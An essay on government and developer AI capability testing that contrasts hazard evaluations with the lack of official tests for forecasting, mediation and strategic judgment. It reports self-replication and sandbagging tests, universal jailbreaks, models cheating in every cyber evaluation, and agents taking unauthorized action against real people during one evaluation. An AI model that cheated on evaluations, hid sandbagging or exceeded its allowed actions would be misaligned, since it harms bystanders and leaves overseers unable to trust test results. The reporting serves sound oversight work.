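# The imbalance between official testing of AI hazards and of AI coordination skills

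## What capability tests are and which skills are at issue

AI developers and government institutes test new AI models to find out what they can do, usually before release and often afterwards. The tests that carry official weight look mostly for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or running for long stretches without human control. No known official program of comparable size tests for some other abilities that governments might care about, such as estimating the odds of a war, helping two sides settle a dispute, or advising a minister on strategy. People concerned with the risks of AI disagree about whether this imbalance does harm, and some doubt that it is as large as it looks.

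A capability test, usually called an "evaluation" in the technical literature, is a structured trial of what an AI system can do, with a stated task and a scoring method. A hazard test is a capability test for an ability that could cause large-scale harm. Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens a real obstacle on a credible path to harm. A difficult skill does not necessarily meet this standard. For example, a model that explains uranium enrichment well does not bring an ordinary person much closer to a bomb, because that person still has no centrifuges.

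### How a test works

Testers first have to turn a broad topic, such as knowledge of biology, into something they can measure. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, did this by assembling more than 280 open-ended questions about experiment design, laboratory technique and the output of scientific software. It developed the questions privately, which helps because a model trained on them could recite the answers. The institute describes the test in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025.

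Testers must then score the answers. A multiple-choice test needs only an answer key, but McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting hazard tests, note that the listed options can help a model find the right answer. An open-ended question needs a rubric, a set of score levels with explicit criteria for each, and a grader to apply it. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use another AI model instead. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Best Practice* (2026), advises testers to check a sample of these machine grades against human judgment. The Network, which comprises nine countries and the European Union, also warns that automation leads testers to favor whatever a machine can score easily. A machine can count the correct steps in a laboratory protocol fairly well, but it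 may not judge the wisdom of a peace proposal as well.

A model's first answer to a plain question can fall far below its best, so testers use prompts, tools and repeated tries to get it to show its full ability. This is called elicitation. Testers might tell the model to break the problem into parts, give it a command line, have several copies criticize each other's drafts, or collect many answers and keep the best. The UK AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. On the institute's own hacking tasks, two weeks of concentrated elicitation raised a leading model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points. A low score can therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little elicitation. Testers will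 also overstate a model's ability if they refine their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes in the field.

The last component is an expert baseline, the score of qualified people on the same test. On the British biology questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38%. The best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61%. Without the baseline, a reader would take 61% for a mediocre score. But McCaslin and colleagues point out that small samples of experts give noisy scores, and that an "expert" can be someone who specializes in a neighboring field.

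### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies

The biology test is a question set, a fixed list of problems that are each graded separately. Testers can run question sets quickly and repeat them on every new model. These tests measure a model's knowledge better than its ability to complete tasks.

An agent task gives the model tools, a goal and a working environment, and lets it act over many steps. In one British test, the environment is a "cyber range", a network of computers set up to resemble a target, and the model makes progress by finding nine hidden snippets of text that together trace out an attack. In the 2025 results, models increasingly found the easiest of the first three snippets but seldom the other two. By spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute also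 scores hacking ability by the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

An uplift study is an experiment comparing how well people do a task with and without AI help, and its result is of little use to a policymaker unless the task is named. The UK AI Security Institute had non-experts write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. Those with the model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds differ from probabilities. If, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25, and the model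 group's odds would be 4.7 times that, or 1.175, which is a success rate of about 54%. This is a large effect on writing protocols, but CSIS compares it with a trial in which 153 participants did actual laboratory work with models from mid-2025. In that trial, AI help had no significant effect on completing the multistage task.

Definitions of a capability test vary. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) include only tests of the system alone and treat studies with human users as a separate class. The British institute lists both among its methods for assessing capabilities. The broader definition is more useful for comparing official programs, since an institute can spend its money on either.

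### What makes a test official

Anyone can run a capability test, but a test is official only if a public body runs or commissions it, or if a developer has committed to run it in a published safety framework. A safety framework is a policy stating which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if a model has them. The testing non-profit METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed twelve companies with such policies in 2025. Results usually appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. A system card may also include results from unofficial tests, such as a mathematics score meant to impress customers, but these results do not oblige the developer to do anything.

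Hazard tests get much of their influence from if-then commitments, which are promises that a specified test result will trigger a specified safeguard. Holden Karnofsky works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, the commitment applies if a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can test this directly, because people would have to make and release weapons. Testers therefore set easier tasks, such as questions about chemistry and biology, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail the harder task. The commitment can leave a margin by taking effect when a model comes near the dangerous level, before anyone has shown that it has reached it.

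Under the "then" in Karnofsky's example, the developer may release the model only in a form from which determined users reliably fail to extract the advice. It must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) where terrorists are highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model.

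McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example of how a score enters this chain. A developer states in advance that a result below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher result is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and calls for further testing. This arrangement suits a developer who wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill. It would help a government much less if it wanted to know whether a model's advice was good enough to follow. In either case, the safeguard can be no better than the test it relies on, and in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, worried that capability testing was not mature enough for this role.

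### Forecasting, mediation and strategic judgment

Coordination skills are three abilities that help people foresee problems and reach agreements: forecasting, mediation and strategic judgment.

Forecasting means putting probabilities on future events. Suppose a tester asks whether two warring states will have a ceasefire in force on 30 June, and the model answers 70%. On that date the tester can grade the answer, often with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The 70% answer scores 0.09 if there is a ceasefire and 0.49 if there is none, while a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. A single question is very weak evidence of skill, since things with a 30% chance happen quite often, so testers average over many. *Design sketches* (Forethought,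 2026) separates forecasting from scenario planning, which explores what might happen and what would make the difference. Testers can grade a forecast when its question resolves, but a scenario about 2030 is much harder to check, and impossible to check directly before then.

Mediation means helping parties in a dispute find terms that all of them accept. Unlike a negotiator, a mediator does not work for any one side. Suppose two towns share a reservoir, and each tells an AI model in confidence how much water it needs and what it would give up to get it. The model must draft an agreement that both councils will sign, without revealing what either town said. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes AI systems as both negotiators and mediators, with a delegate for each party and a neutral system between them. It also acknowledges that, even with better models,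 a party will sometimes gain by misstating its position to the mediator, unless the mediator gives up on many good deals. This follows from impossibility theorems.

Strategic judgment means choosing a course of action when other actors will respond and the goals conflict. For example, a minister might learn that China has stopped letting anything leave Taiwan and ask what to do by morning. Jordan Schneider tested models on a similar scenario and discusses the results in ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*. One Chinese model predicted an invasion and expressed little concern, while Anthropic's Claude recommended standing firm. The engineer Florian Brand, who also speaks there, thinks such tests measure judgment and values at once. Weak judgment is easier to recognize in a game. John Chen, who has language models play the strategy game *Civilization V*, finds that they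 can predict a neighbor's retaliation but tend to overlook a third power that could conquer both sides while they fight.

People concerned with AI risk group these skills by purpose. In *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), Forethought wants tools that help people "reason and coordinate" through the arrival of advanced AI. On this view, somebody has to see new dangers early, and some remedies work only if rivals agree to them. AI companies that would all prefer to move carefully may still race, because any company that slowed down alone would fall behind. Officials then have to decide under pressure. ChinaTalk reports that national leaders have begun using models for broad strategic decisions while "flying blind" about the quality of the advice.

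One weakness of this grouping is that price-fixers and coup plotters also need to coordinate, as Forethought itself stresses. Another is that the three skills may not improve together. A model could forecast elections very well and still draft treaties that nobody would sign, so evidence about one skill is only weak evidence about the others.

### Three separate claims

Critics of the imbalance tend to make three claims at once: that official testing is lopsided, that this distorts what people believe about AI or how AI develops, and that someone should fund the missing tests. Counting testing programs can do much to settle the first claim. The second is about causes, so a count can't settle it. The third requires comparing the missing tests with other uses of the money.

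Official testing can be lopsided without distorting what people believe about a product or what its developers work on. If a regulator crash-tested cars but never rated seat comfort, buyers could still judge the seats by sitting in them, and manufacturers would still improve them because buyers care about comfort. The same could be true of AI. Even if governments ran fifty hazard tests and no forecasting tests, readers would still know roughly how well models forecast if newspapers reported the results of public forecasting contests. Developers would still improve their models' forecasting if banks paid for accurate forecasts.

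Missing tests can cause distortion only if they somehow affect beliefs or development. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests one way this could happen. Metrics speed up the development of the skills they measure, because developers can train against them and use them as targets. Even a small speed-up might bring a protective tool into use before the danger it protects against arrives. This argument relies on differential development, the idea of deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. It supports having good metrics, but doesn't obviously support making them official.

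A foreign ministry that already consults a model has reason to pay for a test of the model's advice even if everyone's picture of AI is accurate, so the case for funding does not depend on hazard tests misleading people. If they do mislead people, reporting the existing results more clearly might correct the problem less expensively than a new testing program.

Some people think the imbalance is harmful because it slows the development of the tools people most need for managing dangerous AI, and hides those tools from view. Others think it is justified because scarce testing effort should go first to abilities that could kill large numbers of people if testers missed them. A third group thinks the gap is smaller than it looks because researchers, companies and forecasting platforms already test coordination skills unofficially.

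## What governments and AI developers officially test

The best evidence on whether official testing is lopsided comes from the lists that testing bodies publish of what they test. Britain and the United States each have a government testing center, the European Commission has sought contractors to build tests, and the largest developers have safety frameworks. Nearly all of their lists consist mostly of hazards, but official testers also cover some ordinary abilities, including high-school mathematics.

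### The British program

The British government began testing AI models in November 2023 and studied more than 30 leading systems over the next two years. Its testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, employs over 100 technical staff and has a budget of £66 million for 2025–26. The British science ministry plans to give the institute £60 million in each of the following four years, which it describes as the cost of maintaining current operations (DSIT, 2025). A new line of testing would therefore have to replace an existing one or receive separate funding.

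In its December 2025 trends report, the UK AI Security Institute divides its work into six domains: cyber capabilities, chemistry and biology, autonomy skills, loss of control, safeguards against misuse, and societal impacts. It uses question sets, agent tasks and uplift studies, along with two methods that depend heavily on people. In expert red-teaming, specialists attack a model's defenses, for example by writing jailbreaks, prompts that get it to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. In human-impact studies, the institute measures how using a model affects people, such as whether they become emotionally dependent on it.

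The institute grades its hacking tasks by the experience a human would need. In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks, which suit someone in the first years of a security career. By late 2025, they completed 50%. In 2025, the institute also tested the first model able to complete an expert-level task, which typically requires more than ten years of experience.

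The UK AI Security Institute calculated the 4.7-month doubling time for hacking ability separately. It defined a task's length as the time an expert needs to complete it, timing experts on over a third of the tasks and using expert estimates for the rest. It then calculated the task length at which each model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Leaving out any single model changes the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

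By May 2026 models were nearly too capable for this method to measure. At one doubling every 4.7 months, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed every task of eight hours or more, on every attempt, within about eight months of Sonnet 4.5's release. Only six tasks in the set are that long, and the longest takes 12 hours, so the institute cannot use them to tell where the model would start to fail. It gets measurable results only because it limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes), and it acknowledges that this limit understates what they can do.

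The simulated attacks are close to the same point. The institute has two cyber ranges, and until spring 2026 no model had completed the harder one, "Cooling Tower". A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the other range, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10. Neither range has anyone defending the network, and the institute is now building tougher ones with active defenses.

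Hazard tests therefore need constant rebuilding, which takes money and staff even if the list of domains never grows. They have also become risky to run. In 2026, the institute (AISI) disclosed on its blog that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. It has since changed the security of its testing systems. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so somebody has to check how a model got its score.

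In chemistry and biology, the UK AI Security Institute tests much more than the question set on which models passed the expert baseline. One test asks for help with an experiment that has gone wrong. A model first beat human experts at this in mid-2024, and the best models now score almost 90% higher than the experts in relative terms. Another test includes photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies in a dish, because a novice may not know how to describe the problem in words. Models overtook the experts on this test in mid-2025. They did worse at designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could retrieve the right sequences from online databases but had trouble with the whole design, for example joining the pieces in the wrong order.

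The tests of autonomy and loss of control measure abilities that a model would need to escape human oversight. For self-replication, the institute has a set of 20 tasks, including buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' identity checks. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at early steps, such as getting money and computing power, than at later ones, such as copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The institute also tests for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Some models can do this when told to. A search of more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests found no model openly reasoning about sandbagging without being told to, but the search could have missed a model that sandbagged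 without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to make a model misbehave, whatever its abilities. The institute has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it has tested. The effort required varies a lot. Getting answers to requests about biological misuse took a specialist ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

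According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), these findings inform policy and the institute's daily dealings with AI companies and national security bodies. The institute also checks models' chemical and biological abilities against the developers' own risk thresholds, so a developer's choice of what counts as dangerous can shape part of a government's testing.

### The American center

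The Biden administration set up the American center as the AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

CAISI says its job is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. It focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems, how widely people adopt foreign systems, and the state of international competition. It checks rivals' systems for security flaws, backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control the software) and malign foreign influence. Besides testing, it helps industry write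 voluntary standards and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome.

The remit does not mention forecasting, mediation or strategic judgment, but it does not rule them out. Because the center has to compare the "capabilities" of American and rival systems, it could reasonably assess, without a new legal mandate, which country's models give better strategic advice.

The center gets access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release, and they also allow related research.

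The US center does all this on $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). On that budget, it has to be selective about what it tests. The center has also struggled to keep a director. One lasted only days in spring 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent body, now fills in.

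In February 2025 the center agreed to develop tests with Scale AI, a company that builds data and testing tools. DualChem, the center's first benchmark with an outside partner, appeared twenty months later and covers chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government picked chemistry.

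DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts curated the questions, and people with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are deliberately ambiguous because openly malicious requests are easy for a model to recognize, while a method for making something useful may also make something dangerous. Scale tested about 30 models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered roughly 67% correctly.

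Scale's researchers were more surprised by the models' willingness to answer. They had expected models to refuse questions with high risk and little benefit, and to answer those with low risk and high benefit, but they found no such relationship. Models usually answered even after recognizing that a question might have a harmful use. DualChem thus measures both a model's ability and its judgment about when to withhold it. Scale says it could easily repeat the exercise in any domain the government cares about. If so, official tests are scarce in other domains less because companies can't build them than because governments haven't asked for them.

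### What one American assessment contains

The center's assessment of a Chinese model in July 2026 gives a more concrete picture of its work than the remit does. GLM-5.2 comes from the Beijing company Z.ai, which released the model's weights for anyone to download. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports current results from twelve benchmarks:

| Type of test | Number | What they cover |
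|---|---|---|
| Hazard tests | 2 | Turning software flaws into working attacks; solving hacking puzzles |
| General ability tests | 7 | Software engineering (2), science (2), mathematics (3) |
| Security and safeguard tests | 3 | Resistance to hijacking; refusal of harmful cyber requests; refusal of sensitive biology requests |
| Tests of coordination skills | 0 | None |

More than half of the benchmarks test general ability, although the center presents itself as concerned with demonstrable risks. This is probably because it must also compare Chinese models with American ones, and it needs scores on ordinary work to measure how far a Chinese model trails. It combines the scores into a single scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at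 hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Some of the general tests add little to this comparison. All five models in the assessment scored at least 95% on each of the three mathematics sets, so those scores barely distinguish them. The hacking tests still show clear differences. On ExploitBench, where models try to build attacks from 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

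The safeguard results show why the center measures more than ability. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that the center gave it without one. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

The assessment also compares the center's results with those Z.ai published. Z.ai reported scores on coding benchmarks but none for cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards. Its public testing therefore had the opposite imbalance, covering a useful skill and leaving the hazards to a foreign government. Official hazard testing partly makes up for what some companies do not report.

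The assessment has mixed implications for the argument about coordination skills. When they have a strategic reason, governments are willing to test skills that are useful rather than hazardous. But they chose coding, science and mathematics, which all have answers a machine can check and existing question sets a small staff can reuse.

### Whether the American reports stopped

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9, 2026, that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews. The pause was to last while the government implemented a new executive order on AI, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Later that month, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let the center keep working and, as far as possible, keep publishing. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the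 center's reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products.

The center soon published again. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8 and released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). On July 23, the center and its British counterpart released a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The evaluation covered only hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

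So the June order, if the report of it was accurate, did not stop all publication. By November, however, an Associated Press story carried by ABC News had reported that the center had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress had started asking about this in August. DualChem came out in late October, but Scale published it. Both July assessments were of Chinese models, which would fit a pause mainly on reviews of American ones. That is a guess from two cases, and the GLM-5.2 assessment includes scores for three American models as a comparison.

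Some official testing has moved out of public view. According to Budd, the executive order of June 2, 2026, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. In August, the White House also finalized a voluntary framework for testing models but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

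Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from public lists. An intelligence agency might well test how models forecast a coup or advise on a crisis, since its analysts could use the results, and it would have little reason to announce the work. The part of the order that Budd quotes covers only cyber capability. The public lists safely support conclusions only about public programs, which in practice are the ones that could influence developers, journalists or voters.

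### Europe and the developers' frameworks

The European Commission has gone to outside contractors. Its call for tenders on technical assistance for AI safety, from 2025, offered €9.08 million in six lots. Five of them cover types of risk, and the last pays for shared software:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offense
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how AI systems interact with society
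- an interface for running evaluations of AI agents

The last group is the only one that does not start with a specific harm. Software for running agent evaluations could in principle run a simulated negotiation as easily as a simulated cyberattack, but someone would still have to write the negotiation scenario.

The 2025 safety frameworks of the three best-known AI developers overlapped heavily. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to automate AI research, and treated cyber operations as an area to watch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and harmful manipulation, and discussed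 models that might undermine human control. None of the three had a threshold for forecasting, mediation or strategic judgment. Developers revise these documents often, so the details may have changed.

This omission is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because a framework exists to tie dangerous results to safeguards. A developer that found its model to be an excellent mediator would have nothing to guard against, so an entry for mediation would have no safeguard to trigger. What developers test outside their frameworks is a better indication of whether they neglect coordination skills, and system cards are the obvious place to start looking.

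The frameworks do affect governments indirectly. Because the British institute checks some abilities against developers' own thresholds, a skill that appears in no framework has one fewer route into official testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, but the company stopped tracking it in April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later. These opposite decisions about the same skill suggest that the lists depend considerably on each company's judgment.

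### Persuasion as a hazard

Persuasion is the officially tested skill closest to mediation. The UK AI Security Institute measured it by asking people for their views on political issues, having them talk with a model, and asking again. The score is the average change in attitude, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

The institute also tested what makes a model persuasive. To isolate the effect of size, it gave open models of different sizes the same further training. Larger models changed people's minds more, but training a model specifically to persuade mattered more than size. The institute did this partly by having models imitate persuasive dialogues and partly by having a second model pick the reply most likely to persuade. Small open models trained this way could be about as persuasive as much larger commercial ones, so people who could never afford to build a leading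 model could still produce a persuasive one.

The most effective persuasion strategy was to have the model fill the conversation with facts, but models that did so also made more false claims. *Science* published the study in December 2025.

The same institute found less to worry about when people used models to inform themselves. It surveyed nearly 2,500 British voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to look into election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, some people researched political issues with a model and others searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The institute notes that other studies have found otherwise.

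This research shows that a government body can run large experiments on conversation, with human participants and a measurable outcome, but it doesn't show how well a model mediates. In the persuasion studies, each person talks to the model alone, and the model scores well by moving that person in a chosen direction. A mediator works with at least two people who want different things, and pushing one of them toward the other's view would not be neutral. The result on accuracy is still relevant, because a mediator who uses false claims to win agreement will probably produce a deal that doesn't last.

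Manipulation tests also treat influence over people as something to limit. If a developer responded by making its model less able to change people's minds, the model could become a worse mediator, and no official test in these programs would detect the decline.

### Official tests of useful skills

Several official projects measure AI abilities for their benefits. In February 2026 AISI, which mainly studies risk, published a pilot study with the British government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI models increase workers' productivity on common tasks. In April it published research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and found that the way a user phrases a request affects it. Sycophancy matters for strategic advice because a model may give an official the answer he or she hinted at, but a model that avoids this could still have poor strategic judgment.

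The official test closest to forecasting is still only planned. The UK AI Security Institute expects to expand its chemistry and biology work to cover AI's effect on scientific research, and it wants to measure, among other abilities, how well AI predicts the results of experiments. This is a narrow kind of forecasting, and testers could score it the same way as other forecasts. But a laboratory experiment involves far fewer factors than a war or an election and can often be repeated, so a good score would be weak evidence of skill at geopolitical forecasting.

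In the United States, NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which dates from July 2026, tests AI on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tasks involve technical skills with civilian uses, so the program is another example of an official body choosing what to test for its usefulness. NIST has also drafted guidance on uplift studies, which could apply to helpful tasks as well as harmful ones.

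The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, comes closer to assessing coordination skills. Its AI capability indicators rate AI on five-level scales in nine areas, including social interaction. However, the indicators describe the state of the technology in broad terms and are not used to test each new model as it comes out. A rating for social interaction is also too general for a foreign ministry to judge whether a particular model can help settle a border dispute.

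The British institute would probably also report a coordination test on its blog, where it writes up even small projects, such as a search for faults in its own cloud settings. It published about forty posts between February and October 2026, and none of their titles mentions forecasting, mediation or strategic advice, though titles are only a rough guide to content.

The published lists support a narrower version of critics' first claim. Official bodies and developers' frameworks focus mostly on hazards, and their tests of useful abilities lean toward coding, science, mathematics and office work. Neither set of tests covers coordination skills. Privately run forecasting contests fill some of this gap, but their results lack the official backing that results from the programs below have.

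| Body | What it officially tests | Budget or staff, where known | Coordination skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards, societal impacts | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None among its six domains; persuasion tested as a hazard |
| CAISSI (United States) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; rival countries' models; some coding, science and mathematics | $10 million a year | None named in its remit |
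| Treasury, NSA and cybersecurity agency (United States) | Hacking ability, in a classified process | | None named in the public description |
| European Commission tender | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offense, manipulation, sociotechnical risks, agent evaluation software | €9.08 million in total | None among its six lots; manipulation treated as a hazard |
| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Quantum science, genomics, public safety | | None among these subjects |
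| OECD capability indicators | Broad ratings of AI in nine areas | | Social interaction, rated in general terms |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025 frameworks) | Weapons, cyberattack, automation of AI research; manipulation at Google DeepMind | | None with a threshold |

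## The case that leaving coordination skills untested slows them

The lack of official tests for coordination skills does harm only if something would go better with them. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of the research group Forethought make a detailed case, in their 2025 paper on AI tools, that good metrics would help. They consider rapid AI progress the greatest source of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. They also think AI tools for forecasting and negotiation could help people manage that risk, if the tools arrive in time. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

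1. Metrics tend to speed up the skills they measure, mainly because a model can learn automatically from a score, much as the Go program AlphaGo improved by playing itself.
2. Some valuable skills lack a good metric and good training data, so they improve more slowly than they could.
3. Companies will build most profitable tools eventually, but markets take time to work. A well-chosen push might bring forward an obviously profitable tool by weeks or months, and a less profitable one by many months or even years.
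4. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can decide whether a protective skill arrives before or after the danger it protects against.
5. People who want the protective skills first should therefore build metrics for them, such as benchmarks for negotiation tools.

Developers also chase high scores. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on tests such as ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

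Testing would probably speed up progress on some coordination skills more than others. Traders will pay for good forecasts, and businesses want models that can bargain with suppliers. There is little money in mediating between two towns that share a reservoir, so the lack of a metric probably delays mediation the most.

The argument applies to any metric, including private ones. A government benchmark would speed up the development of a skill more than a private one only if it attracted more attention, came with better data or lasted longer.

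### What three months could change

Suppose that models able to help plan a devastating cyberattack will arrive in month 18. A negotiation tool good enough to get rival AI companies to agree on safeguards will arrive in month 20. For two months, the danger exists and the tool does not. If a good benchmark speeds up the tool by three months, it arrives in month 17 and the order reverses. This result is quite sensitive to the assumptions, as some variations show:

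| Assumption | Hazard arrives | Tool is in use | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No benchmark | Month 18 | Month 20 | Hazard, by two months |
| Benchmark speeds up the tool by three months | Month 18 | Month 17 | Tool, by one month |
| Same, but people need two months to adopt the tool | Month 18 | Month 19 | Hazard, by one month |
| Same as the second row, but the benchmark also brings the hazard forward by two months | Month 16 | Month 17 | Hazard, by one month |

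A tool protects nobody until people use it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that a skill has to arrive early enough for people to build the systems that depend on it. A treaty between rival companies or countries could easily take longer than two months, even with an excellent mediator.

A three-month speed-up puts the tool ahead of the hazard only if the tool would otherwise have come less than three months after it. Suppose, for illustration, that the tool is equally likely to arrive at any time from two years before the hazard to two years after it. The chance that the speed-up changes which comes first is then 3 months out of 48, or about 6%. This could still be worth a lot if the hazard is catastrophic. In most of the other cases where the tool comes late, the speed-up shortens the dangerous period without eliminating it.

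Some people object to speeding up any AI skill because this may bring powerful AI closer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that negotiation tools are peripheral to core AI progress. Better tools might add to the hype and attract investment, but they would also draw talented people away from other AI work, so the net effect is likely to be very small. Where a tool would speed up AI more substantially, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people should weigh that downside against the tool's benefits.

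This reply is fairly convincing for mediation. It is weaker for forecasting and strategic judgment, because a model that gets better at finding evidence or planning against opponents becomes more useful for many other tasks, including cyberattacks. In the example, the benchmark would cancel the tool's lead if it brought the hazard forward by only one month. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing metrics that improve other skills as little as possible, which is harder for a skill as broad as strategy.

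### How a test becomes a training environment

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, points out that a test already contains most of what this requires, since the scoring rubric becomes the reward and the test cases become the practice tasks.

Forecasting shows how directly this can work. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a training system that asks models about real events and uses the negative of the Brier score as the reward:

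reward = −(p − z)²

p is the model's probability and z is the outcome, 1 or 0. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If one attempt gives a ceasefire a 70% chance and another gives it 40%, and the ceasefire happens, the rewards are −0.09 and −0.36. The model then shifts toward whatever reasoning produced the 70%.

The formula also rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a model that answers 70% loses 0.21 on average, while one that answers 100% loses 0.30.

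Researchers can score bargaining too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a language model to act as a buyer. Its reward was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost. If the budget is $50 and the cost is $30, a deal at $35 earns the buyer 0.75, a deal at $45 earns 0.25, and no deal earns nothing. The model learned to open with very low offers, then went through a period of frequent deadlock, and later learned to persuade sellers to accept low prices.

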